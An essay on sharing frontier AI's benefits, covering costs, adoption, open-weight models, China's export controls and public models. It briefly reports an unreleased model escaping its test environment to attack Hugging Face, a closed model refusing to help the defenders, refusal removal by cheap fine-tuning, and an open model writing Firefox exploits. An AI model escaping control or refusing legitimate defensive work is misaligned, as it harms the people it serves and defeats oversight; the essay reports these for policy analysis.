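Companies pay for almost all frontier AI. Publicly funded university research laid much of the groundwork, as it did for HIV drugs, but 91 percent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in all other countries 13.

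Companies seldom publish what it costs to train a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and training runs have grown a great deal since. Spending on data centres is easier to see. *微软第二季营收900亿美元* (雷, 2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending at $35.8 billion for April to June 2026. That is more than three times what the United States spent on GPS in its first two decades, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, Microsoft would spend the equivalent of CGIAR's whole five-decade budget in about five months. It has also committed to years of rent, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026).

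These sums overstate the fixed cost of AI in one respect, because Microsoft's data centres also run ordinary cloud services, and many of their chips answer users' requests instead of training new models. But Microsoft is only one of several companies spending on this scale.

The most common reason owners opened earlier technologies was that donors or taxpayers had already paid for the work. Frontier AI companies have private investors who expect a return, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Competition may still push prices down, as Indian manufacturers did for HIV drugs, but a new AI competitor needs far more money than a maker of generic pills and depends on a few suppliers. The UN panel reports that one company has at least 80 percent of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips (NVIDIA) and the production of the most advanced ones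 (TSMC).

### The marginal cost

A GPS satellite broadcasts the same signal whether ten people or a billion are listening. An AI data centre can answer only so many requests at once, and beyond that limit users have to wait or the owner has to buy more chips. A government that offered free AI to everyone would therefore have to ration it or keep paying for more capacity as use grew.

The cost also recurs. A child needs a few doses of polio vaccine, and a farmer can resow wheat from an earlier harvest, but a person who relies on AI for work will use it every day. The yearly cost depends on which model people use and how much they use it.

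### What a billion users would cost

AI companies charge for API access by the token, a piece of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. They charge one price for the tokens that a model reads and a higher price for those that it writes. The yearly cost of serving N people is

cost = 365 × N × (R × p + W × q)

where R and W are the numbers of tokens that the model reads and writes for each person per day, and p and q are the prices per token.

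OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model released in August 2025, cost $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model when it came out that November, cost $5 and $25. Newer models may be priced differently, so these figures are only a guide to scale.

For light chat, suppose each person sends four messages a day, roughly the average among ChatGPT's weekly users in mid-2025. For each message the model reads 1,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes 500.

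An agent uses far more tokens, because it takes many steps to finish a task and the model rereads the record of its work at each one. Suppose each person gives an agent one task a day, and the task takes 50 steps, with the model reading 40,000 tokens and writing 400 at each. That comes to 2 million tokens read and 20,000 written per person per day. Companies charge about a tenth of the normal price for text a model has just read, and the example assumes this discount applies to 90 percent of the tokens read. It leaves out the small fee some companies charge to store the text.

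| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Light chat, per person per year | $1.83 | $25.55 |
| Light chat, one billion people | $1.8 billion | $26 billion |
| Daily agent task, per person per year | $49 | $876 |
| Daily agent task, one billion people | $49 billion | $876 billion |

Giving a billion people light chat on a small model would cost only a little more each year than the United States spends on GPS. A daily agent task on the same model would cost about as much per person as a year of generic HIV drugs, but only 31.6 million people are on HIV treatment. On the frontier model, the daily task would cost $876 per person each year. The total would be about four times the foreign aid that all rich countries gave in 2024, and the cost per person would be more than three quarters of the World Bank's limit on yearly income per person for low-income countries.

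The weakest assumption is the size of the agent's task. A long programming job could use ten times as many tokens, and a simple errand far fewer. List prices also include the company's profit margin, so the marginal cost is lower. But if a billion people suddenly started using agents, they would probably need more chips than manufacturers could quickly supply, which would push prices up.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so within a few years a small model may do what the frontier model does here. A promise of free basic chat therefore gets cheaper to keep each year, but a promise of the best available model doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because the best model keeps changing and people give it longer tasks. The most expensive option in the table costs about 480 times as much as the cheapest, so an offer of "free AI for everyone" means little unless it specifies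 the model and the amount of use.

### Features without a close precedent

| | Polio vaccine | GPS signal | CGIAR seed | Internet protocols | Frontier AI through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long a version stays near the best | Decades | Decades | Years to decades, until diseases adapt | Decades | Months |
| Can the owner see how people use it? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can the owner cut off one user? | Only by refusing more doses | No, though it can jam a region | Not once the farmer has seed | No | Yes, at once |
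| Range of uses | One disease | Position and time | One crop | Any exchange of data | Most work done on a computer |
| Help to an attacker | Very little | Some, in guiding missiles | Very little | Carries attacks | Can plan and carry out some attacks |

**Models become outdated quickly.** The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The UN panel also cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a year-old model can complete tasks only an eighth to a third as long as the newest model can, and a two-year-old model only a sixty-fourth to an eleventh as long.

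Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries one to two years late but still protected people when they arrived. An AI model that arrives two years late also works as well as it did when new, which may be enough for a farmer asking about a crop disease. The delay does more harm to users who compete with people who have the newest model, such as a software firm in Lagos competing with one in London. A one-time gift of a model, of the kind Sabin made with his virus strains, would lose much of its value within a few years unless the giver kept updating it.

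**The owner can monitor use and cut it off.** Unlike the operator of GPS, a company that offers API access receives every request and can limit or refuse service to one customer without affecting the others. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 雷 reports that Hugging Face first asked a closed frontier model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, concluded that customers should not rely on a single model, though Microsoft also sells alternatives to OpenAI's models.

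This control lets owners catch some misuse and charge different prices in different countries. A vaccine maker can vary its prices this way only if it stops doses from being resold, so cross-subsidy is easier for AI than for vaccines. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, under $5, and that November it began offering new subscribers a free year. But a company can also withdraw a discounted service, and a government could press it to do so. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access while losing practical control over standards and safeguards.

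**One AI system can serve many purposes.** A donor who paid for polio vaccine knew what each dose would do, and CGIAR could measure its results in tonnes of grain. An AI subscription might help a nurse check a diagnosis, a student avoid doing homework, or a criminal write a convincing scam. The closest precedent is the internet's protocols, which can also serve any purpose, but they only carry data and don't perform the tasks themselves. This range of uses makes AI valuable but hard to subsidise well, because a donor can't easily pay for the nurse's use alone. The panel finds that AI built for one specific task brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined and institutions are ready to use it. A donor could buy this kind of AI much as it buys vaccine.

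Some AI abilities are dangerous if misused. GPS posed a milder version of this problem, so the United States gave civilians a less accurate signal for ten years. The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious warning because the model found a way in on its own. The UN panel adds that AI could help inexperienced people commit fraud, break into computers or misuse biotechnology.

According to the panel, leading companies restrict the release of models that cross risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, with no common standard or outside check. If this continues, the public will not be able to use the best AI that exists, even in rich countries. Developers who publish their models' weights lose control over who uses them, and the panel rates their ability to prevent misuse afterwards as almost none.

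### Whether markets already do the job

Benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen access to AI's gains, may be unnecessary if companies spread AI by themselves. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists this as the first of five challenges to benefit sharing. Software spreads more easily than physical goods, and people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all of which have free versions. Poorer countries also have growing populations and rising incomes, which give companies a commercial reason to serve them, as happened with mobile phones.

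People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the web. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after ChatGPT launched. The web took about 15 years to reach its first billion users. AI had an easier start because its users already had phones, computers and internet connections. The web's early users had to buy much of that first.

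The best figures by country come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *微软报告* (2026). "North" and "South" broadly mean richer and poorer countries.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
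|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but the ratio has barely changed. Use is growing at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups, and in the latest quarter it grew slightly faster in the South. If the North's use was growing at a similar pace before 2025, it passed the South's present level around the end of 2023, so the South is about two and a half years behind. That is less than half the average lag of six years for the internet in Comin and Mestieri's study.

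Income also does not fully explain differences in AI use between countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method, found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP. Yet the United States, which builds more leading models than any other country, ranked only 21st in AI use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33 percent. The United Arab Emirates was above 70 percent and Singapore was at 64.3 percent.

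These numbers are estimates. Microsoft takes anonymised data on its own products and adjusts for the devices people own and for internet access. This probably works less well in countries where most people go online only by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that the data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who asked a single question the same as someone who uses AI all day. It can therefore show that AI has arrived in a country, but it gives little information about intensity of use, where Comin and Mestieri found that countries diverged.

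### Languages

AI works best in English and a few other widely used languages. The UN panel estimates that just over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough digital text and users for developers to include them properly. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after allowing for income and internet access.

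Language barriers to using AI can fall quickly. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered about 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese in 2023, 20 points below its English score. By 2024 the gap was 9 points for GPT-4o, and on a harder test in 2025 GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Use in South Korea rose from about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, and much of the early increase came after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Microsoft considers the language improvements a main cause of the growth in use, though Japan also introduced national AI policies in this period.

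AI companies have good reason to improve their models' Japanese and Korean, because Japan and South Korea are rich and produce a lot of text. They are unlikely to make the same effort for Malawi's languages, whose speakers have little money to spend on AI. Cassava and sorghum were in a similar position until public money paid for research on them. Laos is a partial counterexample, since the share of its people who use AI rose by 31 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, although from a low level.

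Weak language support also makes AI less safe. According to the UN panel, models produce harmful answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and their safeguards are easier to get around. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the panel's November 2026 brief, reports that test questions developed with native speakers let countries see how well systems work in their own languages. Such tests would be a cheap public good, but no company has much reason to pay for all of them.

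### Electricity, devices and skills

Much of the gap between North and South comes from the things people need before they can use AI at all.

| Early 2026 comparison | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

AI use is 1.79 times as common in the North as in the South. Dividing by the share of people online lowers the ratio to about 1.3, and dividing by the share with digital skills lowers it to about 1.2. Internet access and skills together therefore seem to account for more than half of the difference. This calculation is rough because the AI figures cover a narrower age group than the others, and because Microsoft's method already adjusts for internet access, so part of the link between access and AI use comes from the method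 itself.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from other evidence. It argues that technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck, and that countries need reliable infrastructure, organised data, skills and good management to use it. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline. The shortage of data centres matters less for ordinary use, since a student in Nairobi can get answers from a computer in Europe, than for a government that wants to keep its health records at home or avoid depending on a foreign company.

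Even people with access to AI may gain little from it without the right institutions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The UN panel attributes this success partly to an existing care network that treated the patients found to have the disease. A clinic with no specialist to refer patients to could use the same software to detect the disease, but its patients would not get treatment.

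### Where the market falls short

The market argument is strongest for basic chat. Companies already offer it free in most countries, at a cost of perhaps a few dollars per user a year. A donor who paid for this access would mostly replace money that companies already spend. The 2 billion people who are offline first need a connection, a device and some training, which free AI would not provide. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* adds that heavy debts leave many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. It argues that the opportunity within their reach is better governance and a business climate that helps firms adopt AI.

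Dennis and colleagues accept that markets might bring AI's benefits to poorer countries over time, but think that deliberate sharing would make this faster and more likely. The difference in speed could be large if AI changes economies as quickly as its developers expect, and small if the gains build up over decades. They also note that some supporters of benefit sharing want poorer countries to have a say in how AI develops. A cheap subscription from a foreign company doesn't give those countries a say, however many people use it.

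The case that markets will spread AI's benefits widely is weakest for agents. Free versions limit how much people can use them, and a daily agent task costs dozens of times as much as light chat. Among formal firms, 23 percent in India and 43 percent in the United States report using some form of AI, and the World Bank finds a wider gap for advanced applications. The gap in intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri describe may already be opening in AI, even though AI has spread faster than the earlier technologies.

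## Could frontier models be given away, as the web's software was?

Several companies already publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best closed ones, which means giving up the control over users that API access allows. CERN's release of the web's software in 1993 was a more complete gift, though, because the software ran on computers that its users already had.

### What a release includes

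To make a large model, a developer gathers and filters an enormous amount of text, trains the model on it, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The end product is the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model, study it, and fine-tune it by training it a little more on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training.

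People who are given a model's weights can't remake the model, because developers seldom publish the training data or the details of their methods. American chemical firms had a similar problem when BASF left vital steps out of its ammonia patent. CERN published the web server's source code, so programmers could read how it worked and rewrite any part of it, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

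Licences differ too. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep its legal notices. The American start-up Thinking Machines used it in July 2026 for Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (another word for weights), according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about AI. Other developers add conditions. Meta's Llama licences, for example, ban certain uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Such terms hardly affect a clinic or a small firm. Most of the leading Chinese models in a table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have unrestricted weights, so their users avoid most of the doubt that hurt Gopher.

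### What a user needs

In 1993 a physicist who wanted the web needed a computer with an internet connection and CERN's free programs. A large AI model also needs chips with enough memory to hold all its weights at once:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can store each parameter in about half a byte with a small loss of quality. The table uses that figure and leaves out the extra memory needed for users' text.

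| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Roughly what it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind) | 31 billion | 16 GB | One good gaming graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | 490 GB | Several data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight data-centre chips each |

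Each of those servers costs several hundred thousand dollars. One installation can serve many people at once, so a ministry or a university might justify the expense, but hardly any household could.

Most people who use a large open-weight model will therefore pay someone else to run it. Openness still helps them, because any firm with the chips can offer the same model. Epoch AI's table includes versions of Kimi and DeepSeek models that the American hosting company Fireworks runs. Hosts compete much as Indian makers of HIV drugs did, but prices have not collapsed in the same way, because hosts still have to pay for chips and electricity. In July 2026, by Tunguz's calculation, the median leading open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper.

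Small models come closer to CERN's gift of the web's software. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. So someone with a good desktop computer can own, for free, a model roughly as capable as the best one a year ago, but most people in poor countries have at most a phone.

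### Who gives models away, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies, mainly Z.ai (which makes GLM), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), make most of the strongest open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025.

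Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the test. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability.

| Source | What it tested | How far open-weight models trail |
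|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
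| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide to everyday use, since developers can tune their models to well-known questions. At the pace of progress the UN panel cites, open-weight models that lag by four to seven months can handle tasks between a third and two thirds as long as those closed models can handle. These figures all come from comparing open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

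Companies give models away because it helps them win users. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that downloadable weights have driven adoption outside China, and that Beijing promoted open development to extend its influence. American export controls limit Chinese firms' access to the best chips, so letting others run the models is probably an easy way to reach customers they could not serve themselves.

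This motive weakens as a company catches up. Meta was once the best-known publisher of open weights, but in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only through an API, according to Epoch AI's table. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models behind an API. CERN had no later version of the web to sell, but an AI company decides with each new model whether to release the weights, so people who rely on open weights depend on the company continuing to release them.

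### Adapting open models in poorer countries

Nobody knows how many people in poor countries use open-weight models, because a developer can't see what happens to a file after someone downloads it. The clearest evidence of use is that people have adapted them. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, fine-tuned Meta's Llama in Swahili to help answer questions that pregnant women and new mothers send by text message. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Recent versions are built on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

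These projects resemble the way national programmes crossed CIMMYT's wheat with their own varieties. The expensive work was already done, and local teams added what the original developer had little commercial reason to supply. But both projects needed staff, money and text in the right languages, which may be harder to get in countries poorer than Singapore.

Free use through an app seems to matter more than downloadable weights. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Most of these users were presumably using DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company can withdraw, rather than running the weights themselves.

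### AI as a digital public good

The United Nations uses the term "digital public good" for open software, data, content or AI that anyone may use and adapt. Such a good must also respect privacy and other laws, do no harm by design, and help to meet the UN's development goals. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance decides what qualifies under a nine-indicator standard, which it revised for AI in 2025.

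Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, asked why hardly any AI system has qualified as a digital public good. According to one of the report's forewords, none has formal recognition. The researchers, from the United Nations University, did the study for the Asian Development Bank. They reviewed policy, legal and technical documents, interviewed experts from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society, and then surveyed 37 people to see whether the same themes came up. With so few people, a correlation between two answers has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the interviews deserve more weight than the survey's comparisons between regions.

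Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree. A developer can release the code, weights, training data and documentation separately and in stages. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test for AI: people must be able to build a substantially similar system. Most open-weight models fail this test because their developers don't disclose enough about the training data. Stinckwich and colleagues instead recommend the Model Openness Framework, a shared scale that describes how open a system is but has no pass mark.

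Training data is one barrier to recognition. Developers often can't show where it came from or whether they may share it, and some data, such as medical records, should stay private. Reviewers also can't tell how a model will behave by reading its code. Most harm happens when a model is used, so checking it once at release is not enough. Stinckwich and colleagues want testing, incident reporting and access to redress to continue for as long as the system is in use.

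Even a model that qualified might not reach the people it is meant for. Participants from countries less ready for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. Stinckwich and colleagues argue that without shared compute and people who can test models locally, open models can still leave countries dependent on others. They recommend public-interest compute for running and fine-tuning models, and public funding for data in local languages. Their conclusion fits the history of the polio vaccine and of CGIAR's crops.

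*Toward public interest AI* (Gimpel, 2024), written for the Alliance, recommends small, task-specific models, which are cheaper, can meet the standard more easily, and suit communities that large companies have no commercial reason to serve. Small models also need less hardware and are easier to test. But a ministry would have to commission a separate one for each task, and general models of modest size have improved so much since 2024 that fine-tuning one may now be cheaper.

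### The case against release

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters or account checks, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single chip and less than $200.

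Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. If people discover a dangerous ability in a closed model six months after launch, its owner can block that ability the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better one and hope that people switch.

The danger is best documented in hacking. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI found through testing that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping its fixes faster. But a criminal gang could easily afford $1,000, and no company could have stopped the attacks by closing the gang's account.

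CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. This lag gives defenders time to prepare for new kinds of attack, but AISI's estimates suggest that it has been shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time.

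### Three replies

Supporters of open weights answer that leaving the best AI with a few companies is also dangerous. Recent events support their argument. The trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), from the Shenzhen government office 深圳市商务发展促进中心, lists a June 2026 US Commerce Department decision to bar foreign entities from using two AI models. Two weeks later the office listed the department's withdrawal of an export-control order on Anthropic's main models. A foreign hospital that relied on a model under such an order could lose access overnight, while a hospital with its own copy of GLM could keep using it.

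This is a good argument for having some open-weight model available as a fallback, but a weaker one for releasing the best models. A fallback can be some months old, and its users still depend on a few companies for chips and the next version. Publishing one company's weights also takes little power away from a rival that keeps a stronger model closed.

Defenders also need access. The usual example is the attack on Hugging Face, which a closed model refused to help the company investigate and an open-weight model helped with. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

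Papadatos is probably right about hospitals. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, and few of the organisations that criminals attack have anyone like that. The case also shows only that a closed model's safeguards blocked a legitimate defender. The model's owner could fix that by checking who its customers are and relaxing the refusals for defenders, without giving everyone the weights.

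The third reply is that companies can release a model after a delay, once defenders have used the newest closed models to find and repair flaws. This works fairly well for software, where a repaired flaw stays repaired if people install the update. It works badly for biology, because instructions for growing a dangerous virus would be as harmful after two years as on the first day. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological misuse among the worries about removable safeguards. A delay also fails if a competitor releases an equally capable model sooner.

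I still think delayed release is the most useful of the three ideas for sharing AI's benefits, if the release date depends on tests of dangerous abilities rather than a fixed schedule. A nurse who wants advice in Swahili loses little by using last year's model. The small models that poor users can most easily run are also the least dangerous, so a rule that held back only the most capable models would harm those users very little.

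### Access for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, keeping it off general sale but giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The Air Force similarly gave civilians a less precise GPS signal than it gave soldiers.

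Selective access can help people who never get access. If a company uses Mythos to repair a flaw in a browser, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update is safer too, because any number of people can use the same repair. Most other uses don't spread their benefits this way. A drug company or a bank with early access to a much better model, for example, would keep most of the advantage, at least for a while.

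The head start is also short. If the lag that AISI measured holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though they may take longer because it is so far ahead of trend. The company chooses who gets access. It has good reason to begin with the big software firms, which protect the most users, and little reason to include a health ministry with its own ageing records system. A published rule for who qualifies, with places for public bodies in poorer countries, would fix part of this problem with little loss of safety.

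The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for hacking risk, but that it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. Open-weight models therefore get less official scrutiny before release than closed ones, even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't withdraw them afterwards.

### China's draft export controls

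Most of the best open weights come from China, so its export rules matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to build on them. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It would prohibit exports of AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code, and of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

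China's technology export controls are lenient towards open releases. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces an interview in which the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, more or less on filing. In 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), the ministry explained that the controls also don't cover use through an API, a website or an app. They do cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms if the Chinese company uses its own cloud.

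| How a foreign user gets a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model on other servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

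The draft leaves the easiest forms of access alone and mostly controls private copies of unpublished models, the form of access that would give a foreign bank or government the most independence. It will do little about dangerous weights already in circulation. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that month that GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks on Firefox, was already available for download.

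Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register certain transfers, and this will continue until the final list takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The exemption therefore seems to work so far, but exporters still need an automatic licence, which the ministries could make harder to get by revising the list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. CERN needed no government's approval to release the web's software, and no government could later narrow that release.

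Meanwhile, Washington is moving to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States, according to the research firm Trivium China. If Beijing also tightened its rules, developers in Nairobi or Dhaka could keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for new ones.

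## Could a government provide frontier AI free, as the United States provides GPS?

A government can provide free AI by training a model and publishing it, running a service that anyone may use, or buying subscriptions from a company and handing them out. Switzerland, South Korea and Malta are each trying one of these in late 2026. The table converts South Korean costs at about 1,450 won to the dollar.

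| | Train and publish a model | Run a public service | Buy subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apertus, Switzerland | AI for All, South Korea | ChatGPT Plus, Malta |
| What the state pays for | Supercomputer time and researchers | Chips that answer people's requests | A company's licences |
| Who gets it | Anyone who can download and run it | South Korea's 52 million residents | Residents who finish a course |
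| Rough cost | About $1 million of computing to extend a small model, billions to try to match the frontier | About $17 a year per daily user | Up to $240 a year per person at the list price |

### Training a public model

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. A grant from the supercomputing centre supported the work, according to the first version's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also understands images and speech.

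Unlike most developers of open-weight models, the Apertus team also published its training code, its methods, a list of its training data and the charter that guides the models' behavior. It used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out. Apertus therefore avoids one of the main barriers to recognition as a digital public good.

Extending a small model is cheap. The new version of the smaller Apertus model was trained on about 4 trillion more tokens, which takes roughly 200,000 chip-hours at the reported speed of about 5,500 tokens per second per chip. South Korea's government expects to pay about 40 billion won ($28 million) to rent about a thousand chips for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*), which works out to about $6 per chip-hour. At that rate, the extra training would cost a little over $1 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments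 and the training of the first version.

Apertus is well behind the frontier. On a test of calling other software correctly, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.1 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size from December 2024. On a test of finding information in very long documents, it scored 66 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model less than half its size, scored 95 percent. Apertus compares better with other models in languages that companies neglect. The smaller version gets 44 percent of words wrong when it transcribes spoken Polish, while three other open models of similar size get 65 to 99 percent wrong.

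People had downloaded the Swiss AI model Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its ability to compete (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one developer or automated program can download a model many times. The Apertus team had no direct feedback from everyday use until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added the new version to its Lumo assistant (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*).

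The model's weakness also makes it safer to give away. Because people who download it can remove its refusals, the team made versions without refusals before release and tested whether they could help with weapons or hacking. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability. A public model as capable as frontier models would not have that defence, and a government would have to decide whether to publish it at all.

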